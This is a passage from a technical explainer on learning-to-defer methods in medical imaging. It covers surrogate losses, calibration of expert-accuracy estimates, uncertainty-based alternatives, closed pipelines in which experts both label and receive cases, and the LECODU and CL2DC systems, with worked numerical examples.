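Its stopping rule depends heavily on the readers making independent errors. If the two readers always make the same mistakes, a label they agree on has an 80% chance of being correct, not 94%. When both miss a faint patch on a film, they agree, the calculated probability passes the threshold, and the method stops before the third reader, who might have noticed the patch, sees the film.

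## How a deferral rule is learned from an expert's record

In Chow's reject option, the classifier incurs a fixed penalty $c$, between 0 and 1, for each case it declines and a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. If its top answer has an 80% chance of being right, the average penalty for answering is 0.2, so it should decline only if $c$ is below 0.2. In general, it should answer when its confidence is at least $1-c$. Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) point out in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* that a fixed penalty amounts to assuming an expert of known accuracy. Setting $c = 0.1$ is right if the declined cases go to a reader who gets 90% of every kind of film right.

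Few readers are equally accurate on every kind of film. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017), the first version of their 2018 work, proves that a reject option with a fixed penalty is the special case of learning to defer in which the expert's loss is the same on every input. It gives the example of a melanoma model that is poor at recognising tumours without pigment. A reject option would pass those tumours to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, patients are better off with the model's uncertain answer.

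Madras and colleagues tested the idea on criminal and health insurance records, with simulated decision-makers and no images. One of these had information the model lacked, but the researchers reversed 30% of its decisions about younger defendants, which made it less accurate overall than the model. The learned rule deferred less often in that group and more often elsewhere, and the best combinations beat both the model and the decision-maker. (A further term in their loss addressed fairness between groups.)

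A simpler version leaves a trained classifier unchanged and tunes two cut-offs on its score, deferring every case that falls between them. CoDoC, a later system, also tunes a deferral range. This kind of rule uses only the score, so it cannot treat two films with the same score differently, even if the expert is good at reading one and bad at reading the other.

### The loss and the best rule

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, wrote the goal as a single loss. Let $x$ be the image, $y$ its true class, $h(x)$ the model's answer and $a$ the expert's answer. The deferral rule $d(x)$ is 1 if the case goes to the expert and 0 if the model keeps it. Then

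$$L(h,d) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}[d(x)=0]\,\mathbf{1}[h(x)\neq y] \;+\; \mathbf{1}[d(x)=1]\,\mathbf{1}[a\neq y]\Big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The loss counts one error whenever the party that decides a case is wrong, so it equals one minus system accuracy.

The best rule follows from looking at one kind of image at a time. Let $p_k(x)$ be the probability that an image like $x$ belongs to class $k$, and $e(x)$ the probability that the expert is right on such an image. If the model keeps the case, the best it can do is to name the most probable class, and it errs with probability $1-\max_k p_k(x)$. If the expert decides, the error probability is $1-e(x)$. The system should therefore defer when

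$$e(x) \;\ge\; \max_k p_k(x).$$

Unlike a plain confidence threshold, the rule also takes the expert's accuracy into account. On one kind of film, the model's highest class probability is 0.80 and the expert is right 90% of the time, so the rule defers to the expert despite the model's fairly high confidence. On another kind, the model's highest probability is only 0.60, but the rule keeps the films with the model because the expert is right just 55% of the time. The table gives the expected errors on 100 films of each kind.

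| Rule | Errors on first kind | Errors on second kind | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Defer when confidence is below 75% | 20 | 45 | 65 |
| Defer everything | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| Compare the model with the expert | 10 | 40 | 50 |

The 75% threshold does worse than no deferral because it sends the expert only the films she reads badly. No other threshold would reach 50 errors, since any threshold that defers films at 80% confidence also defers those at 60%. If the expert were equally accurate on both kinds of film, the best rule would be a threshold set at her accuracy.

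The calculation treats all errors alike and ignores the expert's time. Mozannar and Sontag's general version can weight errors differently and add a penalty for consulting the expert. If the hospital counts each expert reading as 0.15 of an error, the first kind of film stays with the model, because $0.90-0.15$ is less than 0.80. A hospital with a fixed number of expert readings can instead rank films by the expert's advantage over the model and defer those where it is largest.

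The expert may have information that the model lacks, such as the patient's history. The deferral rule cannot use this information directly and can only learn that, on films that look a certain way, the expert is right more often than the image alone would allow.

### Training with an extra output

In practice, nobody knows $p_k(x)$ or $e(x)$, so a network has to learn them from examples. Ordinary training cannot minimise the loss directly, because the loss only counts errors. A slight change to the network's weights usually leaves that count the same, so it doesn't show which way to adjust them. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) studied the simplest case, in which both the classifier and the deferral rule divide the data with a flat boundary. They proved that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm of any kind is guaranteed to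 find a pair much better than a coin toss, even when some pair makes no errors.

Researchers therefore train on a *surrogate loss*, a smooth substitute for the real one. Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate needs only one change to an ordinary classifier, an extra output that stands for "defer". A standard function called softmax turns all the outputs into positive shares that add up to 1. Let $s_k$ be the share for class $k$ and $s_{\text{defer}}$ the share for deferring. For one training image, the surrogate is

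$$\text{loss} = -\log s_y(x) \;-\; \mathbf{1}[a=y]\,\log s_{\text{defer}}(x).$$

The first term of the loss is the usual training loss for a classifier, which is small when the network gives the true class a high probability. The second term applies only if the expert was right on this image, and it is small when the network gives "defer" a high probability. If the expert was wrong, only the first term remains, and training raises the probability of the true class at the expense of all the others, including "defer". If the expert was right, the two terms compete. The loss depends on whether the expert was right, but not on which wrong answer the expert gave.

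Over many similar images, the shares that minimise the average loss are

$$s_k = \frac{p_k}{1+e}, \qquad s_{\text{defer}} = \frac{e}{1+e}.$$

For the first kind of film above, with class probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 and an expert accuracy of 0.90, the shares are 0.42, 0.11 and 0.47. "Defer" has the largest share, so the film goes to the expert. For the second kind, the shares are 0.39, 0.26 and 0.35, so the model classifies the film itself. Every share has the same denominator, so the option with the largest share is always the one the best rule would choose. Researchers call a surrogate with this property *consistent*. The guarantee assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to represent the best answer.

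Mozannar and Sontag also allowed a weight $\alpha$ on the first term for images the expert got right. With a weight below 1, training puts less emphasis on classifying these images correctly, which helps when the model is too simple to learn everything. In 200 trials on artificial data with flat boundaries, a weight of zero gave accuracy 6.4 percentage points higher on average than training the two parts separately, while weights of 0.5 and 1 gave no advantage. However, the consistency guarantee holds only for a weight of 1.

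Engineers can also train the two parts separately. They train a classifier, train a second model to predict when the expert will be right, and defer when the expert is more likely to be right than the classifier. With unlimited data this also leads to the best rule, but joint training did better when data was limited. On small photographs of ten kinds of object, with only 2,000 training images and a simulated expert who knew half of the classes, Mozannar and Sontag's joint method reached 70.1% accuracy and the separate one 62.3%. With the full training set, the joint method's advantage was about one percentage point, averaged across a range of simulated experts.

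### A chest X-ray test with a simulated expert

Mozannar and Sontag's medical test used about 224,000 chest X-rays from CheXpert and covered five findings, including an enlarged heart and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). This work is behind the MIT system that VentureBeat described.

The study used a simulated expert instead of a radiologist. In the main test, this expert was always right on films that showed a support device, such as a pacemaker or tube, and right 70% of the time on all others. The researchers reasoned that a patient with such a device may have a medical history known to the expert.

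The researchers compared the joint method with the separate approach and with a rule that deferred the films on which the classifier was least confident. At every level of coverage, the combined system's AUC was highest with the joint method and lowest with the confidence rule. The joint method's best AUC was 0.016 to 0.043 higher than the separate approach's, depending on the finding. When they made the expert 70% accurate on every film, the separate approach lost its advantage over the confidence rule, as expected in theory for an expert of constant accuracy.

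Another weakness of the confidence rule was that it never deferred films the classifier called negative, including those in which the classifier had missed disease. Most films do not show any given finding, so the classifier was very confident in its negative calls.

The experiment shows that the method can find a sharp boundary in an expert's skill when the boundary follows something visible in the image. Real readers' skill is probably harder to learn. Dr A's accuracy falls gradually as the patch gets fainter, and no distinct object, such as a pacemaker, marks the films she reads well. The experiment also took its "truth" from the software that extracted CheXpert's labels from written reports, so when the software had labelled a film wrongly, the simulated expert counted as right for giving the same wrong answer.

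### When the estimate of the expert is wrong

A network trained with the surrogate can choose correctly between the model and the expert and still give a poor estimate of the expert's accuracy. Rearranging the formula for the "defer" share gives the estimate

$$\hat e = \frac{s_{\text{defer}}}{1-s_{\text{defer}}}.$$

A share of 0.47 corresponds to an accuracy of about 90%. But training doesn't prevent the share from rising above one half, and a share of 0.60 would correspond to an impossible accuracy of 150%.

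*Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) simulated an expert who was right on 75% of photographs from five classes and 20% of those from five others. The network estimated the expert's accuracy at above 100% on 39.4% of the 10,000 test images.

The network may still defer the right cases when its estimates of the radiologist's accuracy are wrong, because the decision depends only on which output is largest. But the errors matter if a hospital uses the estimates themselves. If the estimates are too high, a hospital that subtracts a penalty for the radiologist's time will defer too many films. A hospital that reports the risk of error for each deferred film will report zero risk wherever it has rounded an estimate above 100% down to 100%.

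Estimates are *calibrated* if they match how often the expert is right. For example, the expert should be right in 70% of the cases where the estimate is 70%. After rounding down the impossible values, Verma and Nalisnick found an average gap of 7.6 percentage points between the estimates and the expert's actual accuracy. They then replaced the shared softmax with separate yes-or-no questions, one for each class ("is it this class?") and one for the expert ("will she be right?"). Each answer is a probability between 0 and 1, and the answers don't have to sum to 1. This reduced the gap to 3.0 points, and the new loss is also consistent.

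They repeated the comparison on 10,015 skin images in seven diagnostic categories. The expert was another neural network, which had patient details that the main model lacked and was right 74% of the time. Using separate questions again brought the estimated risks of expert error much closer to the true ones, with about the same overall accuracy as the other methods. The experiment doesn't show that the estimates would be as good for a dermatologist, whose mistakes may be harder to predict than a network's.

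Cao and colleagues later showed that the original loss has this problem because it treats "defer" as one more class, interchangeable with the rest, and not because it uses softmax. Class probabilities must add up to 1, but the expert's accuracy can be high or low whatever those probabilities are. They proved that any loss of this form that treats all the outputs alike has the same problem, and that capping the estimates does not really fix it. Their own version keeps softmax for the classes and estimates the expert's accuracy separately.

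A model can be well calibrated on average and still be overconfident about a rare disease. Suppose a model reports 95% confidence on each of 1,000 films. It is right on 922 of the 950 films that show common conditions or none, but on only 28 of the 50 (56%) that show a rare disease. It is right on 950 films overall, which matches its stated confidence. If an expert is right on 90% of all films, a rule that compares her accuracy with the model's confidence will never defer to her, even on the rare-disease films where she would have done far better. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on confidence estimates in medical AI, cites evidence from Lechuga Lopez and colleagues that this kind of miscalibration can make abstention harmful for under-represented conditions. Engineers therefore need to check calibration for each disease, but a rare disease may have too few cases for a reliable check.

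The basic method has changed little since 2020. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, start from the same loss and best rule, and list later work that corrects other weaknesses or adds more experts. They note that most of this work assumes an expert's reliability never changes. *DeferredSeg* chooses between model and expert for each pixel, so an expert can take over part of an outline.

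### The training data and what can go wrong with it

Each training example needs the image, the truth and the expert's own answer. Mozannar and colleagues stress that the last two must be separate, even when both come from people. In their example, the truth could be the consensus of at least three radiologists, and the expert's answer the reading of another radiologist outside that group. They call such data expensive to collect because at least four radiologists would have to read every image.

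A deferral rule can only use differences that appear in the image. If Dr A reads badly at the end of a shift, the image doesn't show it, so the rule will use her average accuracy at all hours. Missing information also limits the classifier. When Mozannar and Sontag covered the left side of every chest X-ray in both training and testing, all the methods performed considerably worse, although the joint method still performed best. If a hospital has too few images, or its images come from a different scanner, the estimates of both the classifier's and the expert's accuracy become unreliable.

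Random mistakes in the recorded truth do less damage to the rule than one might expect. Suppose the recorded truth for a yes-or-no finding is wrong on a random 10% of films. An expert who is right 90% of the time then appears to be right 82% of the time, and a model that is right 80% of the time appears to be right 74% of the time. Both figures move toward 50%, but the expert stays ahead and the rule still defers to her. If the recorded truth contains the same errors the expert makes, however, her accuracy is overstated, and she can appear better than a model that is actually more accurate.

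Hospitals mostly order confirmatory tests, such as a biopsy or culture, when somebody already suspects disease. If engineers train only on patients who had such a test, they leave out most films that everyone called normal. Any disease the expert missed on those films is then absent from her record of mistakes.

**The expert's answers** are often the scarcest part of the training data. If Dr A has read 20 films with a faint patch and was right on 14, her estimated accuracy is 70%, but her true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. That range is too wide to tell whether she or a model with 75% confidence should read the next such film. Mozannar and Sontag's theoretical analysis suggests that learning to defer to a particular expert takes more data than learning when to reject.

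One remedy is to fill the gaps with predictions. Mozannar and Sontag used 50,000 photographs without human answers and about 5,000 with them. They trained a model on the smaller set to predict when a person would be wrong, used it to fill in the missing records, and trained the deferral system on both sets. The system reached 96.3% accuracy, against 95.1% for the separate approach and 95.2% for the simulated person alone. The simulated person's answers came from real people's labels of everyday objects. A radiologist's mistakes may be harder to predict because they are rarer on some diseases and depend on subtler features.

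Another remedy is to pool many people's answers. Madras and colleagues suggested this, reasoning that decision-makers tend to share patterns of error. But the pooled record describes an average reader, and the radiologists Yu and colleagues studied differed far too much for an average to describe each of them well.

An expert's answers can also be accurate but come from a setting that differs from the one where the deferral system will be used. Radiologists who wrote archived reports could usually see earlier films and clinical notes. If the system shows the expert a single film without notes, her record will probably overstate how well she reads it.

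### Learning to defer without an expert's record

Most public collections do not record individual readers' answers, so many researchers leave the expert out and assume a constant cost of deferral. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, used this approach in a method that works in two stages:

1. Train 50 copies of a diagnostic network from different random starting points. Each copy gives a probability of disease for every patient. Calculate two measures of uncertainty from these 50 probabilities.
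2. Feed the 50 probabilities and the two measures into a small second network, which either gives a diagnosis or defers.

The second network trains with Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate loss, except that the "defer" term applies to every patient with a fixed weight. This treats the expert as equally accurate on every kind of case, so the method is in effect Chow's reject option with a better measure of the model's uncertainty.

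Liu and colleagues used chest X-rays from a Boston hospital to test a new deferral method that takes uncertainty into account, with 17,102 films for pleural effusion and 15,838 for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). They scored each system by F1, which combines the share of its positive calls that are right with the share of actual cases it finds. For pleural effusion, a single network without deferral scored 0.84. To reach 0.96, an earlier method that did not use uncertainty deferred 69% of patients, while the new one deferred 36%. For pneumothorax, the earlier method deferred 75% of patients to reach 0.84, and the new one deferred 51%.

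These scores cover only the patients whom the model kept, so they don't depend on any assumption about the clinicians. Liu and colleagues also calculated a score for all patients, assuming that clinicians diagnose every deferred patient correctly. For pleural effusion, both methods were right on about 96% of the patients they kept. The table combines this figure with different clinician accuracies to give the accuracy of the whole system.

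| Clinicians' accuracy on deferred patients | New method (36% deferred) | Earlier method (69% deferred) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97.4% | 98.8% |
| 90% | 93.8% | 91.9% |
| 75% | 88.4% | 81.5% |

If clinicians are always right, deferring more patients is safer, and the new method's benefit is the time it saves. If they are right 90% of the time, the new method is also more accurate. The choice between the two methods therefore depends on the clinicians' accuracy, which the study did not measure. That accuracy might also differ between the methods, since they defer different patients.

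Another reason to treat the F1 scores with care is that the earlier method's score for pneumothorax apparently measures how well it recognised patients without the condition. Among the patients it kept, the method found only 42% of those with pneumothorax, so its F1 score for finding the condition could be no higher than 0.59, yet the study gives 0.84. The new method found 85% of the pneumothorax cases it kept, so the two methods differed greatly in how much disease they missed despite having the "same" F1 score. For pleural effusion, the two methods found 97% and 98% of cases, so the comparison holds.

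Some of the gain may also come from using 50 networks instead of one. But a rule that deferred only when the networks disagreed would not have deferred any patients on either chest X-ray task, because all 50 networks gave the same diagnosis for every patient, including the patients they got wrong.

The weight on the "defer" term is also hard to tune. Liu and colleagues state that lowering it makes the system defer more, and their results agree, but their printed formula would have the opposite effect. Even a small reduction, from 0.80 to 0.77, raised the share of pleural effusion patients deferred from 70% to 82%.

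### Uncertainty estimates as an alternative

A hospital that lacks the expert's record could skip learned deferral and use a good uncertainty estimate instead, sending clinicians the cases with the highest uncertainty. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, compared the two approaches on 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye. About 3% of the photographs showed glaucoma, an eye disease that damages nerve fibres and can cause blindness.

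They tested two learned methods, including Liu and colleagues', and five ways to estimate uncertainty. The simplest used the network's own output and treated values near 0.5 as uncertain. The others made ten predictions for each image and measured how much they varied. One trained ten separate networks, and another, called SWAG, drew ten sets of weights from a distribution based on the weights' path during training. The researchers then measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on healthy eyes and on eyes with glaucoma, among the images each method kept. If a method defers likely mistakes, this figure should rise as it defers more images.

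Accuracy rose as more images were deferred using the network's own output, SWAG or one other uncertainty method. A fourth method, Monte Carlo dropout, deferred the wrong images, and its accuracy fell steadily. Both learned methods improved at first, but one got worse after deferring about 15% of images and the other after about 40%. They were also hard to control, because a slight change in the deferral cost could greatly change the number of deferred images. Some uncertainty methods had a similar problem, because their estimates were so close together that thresholds had to differ in the fourth or fifth decimal place.

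Liu and colleagues' method mostly deferred images with glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. Wundram and Baumgartner regard this as an unwanted shortcut, but it might be useful in a clinic. Suppose 30 of 1,000 patients have glaucoma, and a system defers 25 of them and misses the other five. Its balanced accuracy on the patients it keeps is at most 50%, because it recognises none of the glaucoma among them. That measure leaves out the 25 deferred patients, and if the clinicians diagnose them correctly, only five patients go undiagnosed. The group of ten networks had the highest AUC in the study, yet without deferral it missed about half of the glaucoma cases, which would be 15 of the 30.

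Unfamiliar images made the learned methods less reliable. Wundram and Baumgartner added blur or random noise to the test photographs at five levels of severity. Blur changed little for most methods. With moderate noise, Liu and colleagues' method lost accuracy on the images it kept at every rate of deferral, so it was deferring cases it would have got right. With the other learned method, changing the penalty to encourage deferral sometimes reduced it. Only two uncertainty methods, SWAG and a Bayesian neural network, still improved as they deferred more.

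The researchers also tested the models on photographs from a camera not used for the training data. Every model classified these so poorly that the researchers did not test deferral on them. Uncertainty estimates may work on noisy images, but this result gives no reason to trust them after a hospital changes its equipment.

The study covers one disease and two learned methods, neither of which used an expert's answers. It therefore compares ways of judging when the model is likely to be wrong. Better uncertainty estimates would improve that half of the deferral rule. The rule would still send films to the expert when the model has a 60% chance of being right and she has a 55% chance, because only her own record, checked against the truth, can show that she is the weaker reader of those films.

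## When the same experts supply the labels and receive the deferred cases

The standard deferral loss, as *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) describes it, compares the human's prediction with a ground-truth label. The proof that training leads to the best rule also assumes that this label is known, but often it isn't. Medical images may have no definitive label because nobody has a final pathology result, as *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) points out. According to *Learning to Complement with Multiple Humans* (2023), researchers had solved each half of this problem separately. Methods for noisy labels tolerate bad training data but don't involve people once the model is in use, while methods that do involve people rely on clean labels for training.

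A hospital without true labels can train on expert labels with the same software, but the loss then counts disagreements with the labeller rather than true errors. This does little harm if the labeller's mistakes are unrelated to everyone else's, but a great deal if the labeller also receives the deferred cases, because the loss then treats that expert's mistakes as correct.

### Agreement in place of correctness

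Take a yes-or-no finding and a labeller who is right with probability $b$. Let $q$ be the true accuracy of the expert or of the model, and suppose the labeller's mistakes are independent of theirs. With only two possible answers, someone agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong, so the measured accuracy is

$$b\,q + (1-b)(1-q) = (1-b) + (2b-1)\,q.$$

If $b$ is above one half, the rate of agreement with the labels rises with $q$, so whoever is truly more accurate also agrees with the labels more often. That is why an expert with 90% accuracy still agreed with the labels more often than a model with 80% accuracy when a random tenth of the recorded answers were wrong.

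The more accurate of the expert and the model still scores higher, but the measured gap is the real gap multiplied by $2b-1$, where $b$ is the fraction of labels that are right. With $b = 0.75$, a 10-point lead is measured as 5 points. If the hospital counts each expert reading as 0.06 of an error, the expert's real lead justifies deferral but her measured lead doesn't, so the model keeps films it should defer. A hospital with a fixed number of expert readings can also use them on the wrong films. Suppose the expert leads by 12 points on faint patches, where labels are right 70% of the time, and by 8 points on dense ones, where labels are right 95% of the time. Her measured leads are 4.8 and 7.2 points, so the dense patches go to her first.

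Suppose Dr A, who is right on 80% of films, wrote the labels, and the engineers measure her accuracy against them. She agrees with herself every time, so her measured accuracy is 1.00. A model that is right on 90% of films, with errors independent of hers, agrees with her when both are right (0.72) or both are wrong (0.02), so its measured accuracy is 0.74. The rule therefore defers to Dr A. If all films are alike in this respect, the system is right 80% of the time, whereas the model alone would be right 90% of the time.

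This illustration assumes two possible answers, independent errors and no penalty for using Dr A's time. In practice, a model trained on her labels would probably learn some of her systematic mistakes, which would raise its measured accuracy and lower its true accuracy. Its measured accuracy still could not exceed that of a reader who scores 1.00.

In Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate, the "defer" term applies only to images the expert got right. Here it applies to every image, so the "defer" share settles at one half and no class can exceed it. Adding a penalty $c$ for Dr A's time would let the model keep the films on which it predicts her label with a confidence of at least $1-c$, which is Chow's reject option again. The expert's record that the engineers collected has no effect on which films she receives.

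A hospital might instead judge Dr A by the labels of a colleague, Dr B. If the labeller is wrong on a share $u$ of films, the reader on a share $v$, and both on a share $w$, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, and so agree on

$$1 - u - v + 2w.$$

If both doctors are right on 80% of films and the model stays at 90%, with its errors independent of Dr B's, the result depends on how many mistakes the doctors share.

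| Films in 100 that both doctors get wrong | Dr A's measured accuracy | Model's measured accuracy | Who appears better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (independent errors) | 68% | 74% | Model |
| 7 | 74% | 74% | Neither |
| 10 | 80% | 74% | Dr A |
| 20 (identical errors) | 100% | 74% | Dr A |

Dr A makes 20 mistakes in 100 films, and Dr B would share four of them by chance. If Dr B shares eight, the rule picks the weaker reader. Two radiologists who both tend to overlook faint patches could easily share that many.

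### The closed pipeline

In a *closed pipeline*, the experts who receive deferred cases also supply the training labels. *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2022) introduced the term and studied bias in such pipelines. Its example is a company that wants to automate part of its hiring but has no suitable past data. The company asks employees to judge the first applicants and trains a classifier on their decisions. The classifier gradually takes over the clear cases, while doubtful applicants still go to the same employees.

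Their deferral rule gives each decision-maker a weight for each kind of case. The classifier counts as one of the decision-makers, and the weights add up to 1. For each case, the system draws one or more decision-makers, favouring those with larger weights, and takes the majority's answer. If the truth $y$ is known, training then adjusts the weight $D_i$ of each decision-maker $i$, who gave answer $e_i$:

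$$D_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} D_i + \delta_{\text{reward}} & \text{if } e_i = y,\\ D_i - \delta_{\text{penalty}} & \text{if } e_i \neq y.\end{cases}$$

Keswani and colleagues argue that earlier training methods, including Mozannar and Sontag's, amount to this kind of update. A closed pipeline has no $y$, so it uses the group's own decision. An expert's weight rises when they agree with that decision and falls otherwise.

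Keswani and colleagues consider two groups of people and assume that every expert is biased against one of them. Each expert is right half the time about that group and always right about the other. Suppose 70% of the experts are biased against the first group and 30% against the second. If the system starts by choosing one expert at random, its accuracy is $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.65$ for the first group and $0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.85$ for the second. They prove that training on the pipeline's own decisions does not, on average, reduce this 20-point gap.

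The proof covers a system that consults one expert per case. In a small example, ten experts start with weights of 0.10 each. Seven of them guess about the first group, and the other three are unbiased. The consulted expert's answer becomes the label, so that expert always counts as right and gains 0.09 in weight, while the other nine lose 0.01 each. The system consults an unbiased expert 30% of the time, which raises its accuracy for the first group from 65% to 68.5%, and a guessing expert 70% of the time, which lowers it to 63.5%. The average therefore stays at exactly 65%.

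A single hospital would not get the average result, however. Because the reward does not depend on being right, all ten experts are equally likely to build up a large weight. If training continued until one expert held all the weight, there would be a 70% chance that expert was a guesser.

Consulting more experts per case changes the result, and the direction of the change depends on whether they make the same errors. Suppose all ten experts vote on each case from the first group, with a coin toss to settle ties. If the seven biased experts guess independently, their errors partly cancel out and the majority is right about 86% of the time. The three unbiased experts therefore agree with the majority on 86% of cases, and the seven on only 58%, so training correctly shifts weight toward the unbiased experts. But if the seven always make the same mistakes, they win every vote and agree with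 the label 100% of the time. The unbiased experts agree with it only 50% of the time, so training shifts weight toward the seven. Adding readers to a closed pipeline can therefore help with random error but entrench a shared bias.

### Matching experts to cases in advance

Keswani and colleagues address this problem by starting with an estimate of each expert's strengths. A *similarity function* scores each expert from 0 to 1 on each category of case, and the initial weights are based on these scores. The early labels then come mostly from suitable experts, so training begins with better labels.

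Even a rough match helps. The table reuses the 70/30 example, with a score of 1 for unbiased experts and a lower score for biased ones, and gives the accuracy before any training.

| Score of a biased expert | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no information) | 65% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 91% |
| 0.2 | 84% | 96% |
| 0 (perfect information) | 100% | 100% |

Training can also identify good experts whom the scores underrated, but the proof requires prior information good enough to give accurate experts, together, more than half of the initial weight for that category. In the 70/30 example, biased experts would need a score below about 0.43 to meet this condition.

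Keswani and colleagues propose two ways to use the scores. *Strict-Matching* uses them only to set the starting weights. *Smooth-Matching* keeps mixing them in, but their influence after $t$ cases is $T/(t+T)$, which falls to one half after $T$ cases.

Strict-Matching and Smooth-Matching were tested with simulated experts and no medical images. The first test used artificial points in two colours. One simulated expert was always right about orange points and right 20% of the time about blue ones, and the other was the reverse. A classifier could learn the orange points, but the blue labels were random, so no classifier could exceed 75% overall. Neither the classifier nor the deferral rule was given the colour. With no prior information about the experts, the system reached 60%, the same as either expert alone. With prior scores of 0.6 for the right expert and 0.4 for the wrong one, Strict-Matching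 reached 92% in the run described in detail. Smooth-Matching peaked at about 75% because it updated the weights more slowly.

In the second test, 40 simulated experts judged whether tweets in standard English or African-American English were offensive. Each expert was 30 percentage points less accurate on one dialect than on the other, and 30 of the 40 were weaker on African-American English. Committees of five decided each case. The two dialects' names seem to be swapped in the results, since the stated error rates imply that a random committee would do worse on African-American English, but the printed figures show the opposite. The table therefore describes each dialect by how well most experts judged it.

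| Method | Dialect most experts judged badly | Dialect most experts judged well |
|---|---|---|
| Random committee | 66% | 87% |
| Strict-Matching, two experts matched per dialect | 72% | 88% |
| Smooth-Matching, two experts matched per dialect | 72% | 90% |

Ordinary training with no prior information already reached about 70% on the first dialect, so two matched experts per dialect added only about two points. Results varied by around five points between repetitions. The gap narrowed as the researchers matched more experts. Every simulated expert erred independently, which suits a method that relies on majority votes. Keswani and colleagues call for a test with real experts and explain that public datasets rarely combine individual answers with information about the people who gave them.

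The method's main drawback is that it needs a similarity function. Keswani and colleagues suggest taking it from a survey of the experts' backgrounds or from records of their fields. A radiology department knows who trained in chest imaging, but that may not be enough. The six Thai radiologists who read for tuberculosis were all experienced thoracic specialists, yet one missed cases at more than twice the rate of another.

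Another suggestion is to collect a small set of cases with known answers and see which ones each expert gets right. This measures skill directly, but in medicine it requires biopsies or cultures, and the hospital adopted a closed pipeline because it lacked them. The system also needs to know which category a case belongs to before anyone has read it. And if every available expert misses a certain kind of disease, the similarity function has no better expert to favour.

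### Training on a consensus: LECODU and CL2DC

Two systems for medical images avoid the need for prior information by collecting several labels per image. In Zhang, Ai and colleagues (2024), *Learning to Complement and to Defer to Multiple Users*, the researchers present LECODU, which can let the model decide alone, hand the case to one or more experts, or combine the experts' answers with the model's. They train it in three steps:

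1. Train a classifier with a method designed for noisy labels, using one reader's label per image.
2. Give the images, all readers' labels and the classifier's predictions to an algorithm called CROWDLAB. It returns a consensus label for each image and a quality score between 0 and 1. Discard images that score 0.5 or less.
3. Treat the consensus as the truth. Train one network to choose who decides and another to combine the answers, with a charge for each expert consulted.

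With three experts, the first network chooses among seven options: the model alone, the model with one to three experts, or one to three experts without the model. LECODU treats all experts as interchangeable and draws them at random. Zhang, Ai and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic because experts differ in accuracy.

CL2DC, which Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues introduced later in 2024, keeps the consensus step but can select a particular expert. For each image, it uses the model alone, the selected expert alone, or both together. Its loss compares each option's answer with the consensus label.

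Simply minimising this loss brings coverage close to zero. The revised version, Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), explains this by the usual assumption that experts are more accurate than the model. Judging experts by a consensus that includes their own answers would push the system the same way. Whatever the cause, CL2DC needs a constraint. Let $g(x)$ be the probability that the system leaves image $x$ to the model alone, $\bar g$ its average over the training images, and $\varepsilon$ the coverage the hospital wants. Training adds the penalty

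$$\beta\,\big[\max(0,\ \varepsilon - \bar g)\big]^2,$$

and $\beta$ grows as training goes on. The penalty is zero once average coverage reaches the target. A hospital can therefore set the workload directly, without searching for a charge per reading that happens to produce it.

Both systems used Chaoyang, a collection of about 6,160 small images cut from colon slides. Three pathologists had sorted every image into one of four classes. LECODU's classifier alone was right on 82% of the test images. LECODU was more accurate than the methods it was compared with at every level of expert workload, and on several datasets its accuracy peaked well before it had used all the expert answers.

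CL2DC's tests also included chest X-rays from the NIH collection, which three readers had checked for airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs), and skin images with two simulated experts. The table gives the area under the accuracy-coverage curve, which is roughly the average accuracy across all levels of coverage.

| Method | Colon, three pathologists | Colon, two weaker pathologists | Chest X-rays | Skin, simulated experts |
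|---|---|---|---|---|
| DaF (one expert, drawn at random) | 84.1 | 81.9 | 88.3 | 88.4 |
| Multi-L2D (defers to a named expert) | 87.9 | 83.0 | 90.1 | 89.6 |
| LECODU (experts interchangeable) | 85.7 | 82.9 | 88.2 | 90.2 |
| CL2DC | 88.9 | 84.8 | 91.5 | 91.5 |

CL2DC scored highest on every dataset, but on the colon images, labelled by three pathologists, it led Multi-L2D by only one point, averaged over three runs. Choosing a specific expert seems to matter most when the experts' accuracies differ widely. The pathologists' recorded accuracies on the colon images were 91%, 88% and 99%, and both methods that choose a specific expert beat LECODU, which picks experts at random.

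Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues caution that CL2DC needs roughly balanced classes in training. They therefore chose airspace opacity, which was fairly common in the collection of chest images, but most diseases in a screening clinic are much rarer.

### Whether a consensus can remove shared error

A consensus removes much random error. Zhang, Ai and colleagues checked how often the consensus labels in their training sets matched the recorded truth.

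| Training labels | Majority vote | CROWDLAB |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs, labels from real people | 91% | 98% |
| Everyday photographs, simulated readers wrong 20% of the time | 94% | 99% |
| Everyday photographs, simulated readers wrong 50% of the time | 69% | 98% |
| Colon slides, three pathologists | 99% | 99% |

CROWDLAB did best where simulated readers made many scattered mistakes. A classifier can learn despite these mistakes, because most images of a given object still have the right label, or at least don't all have the same wrong one. On the colon slides, CROWDLAB did no better than a simple vote.

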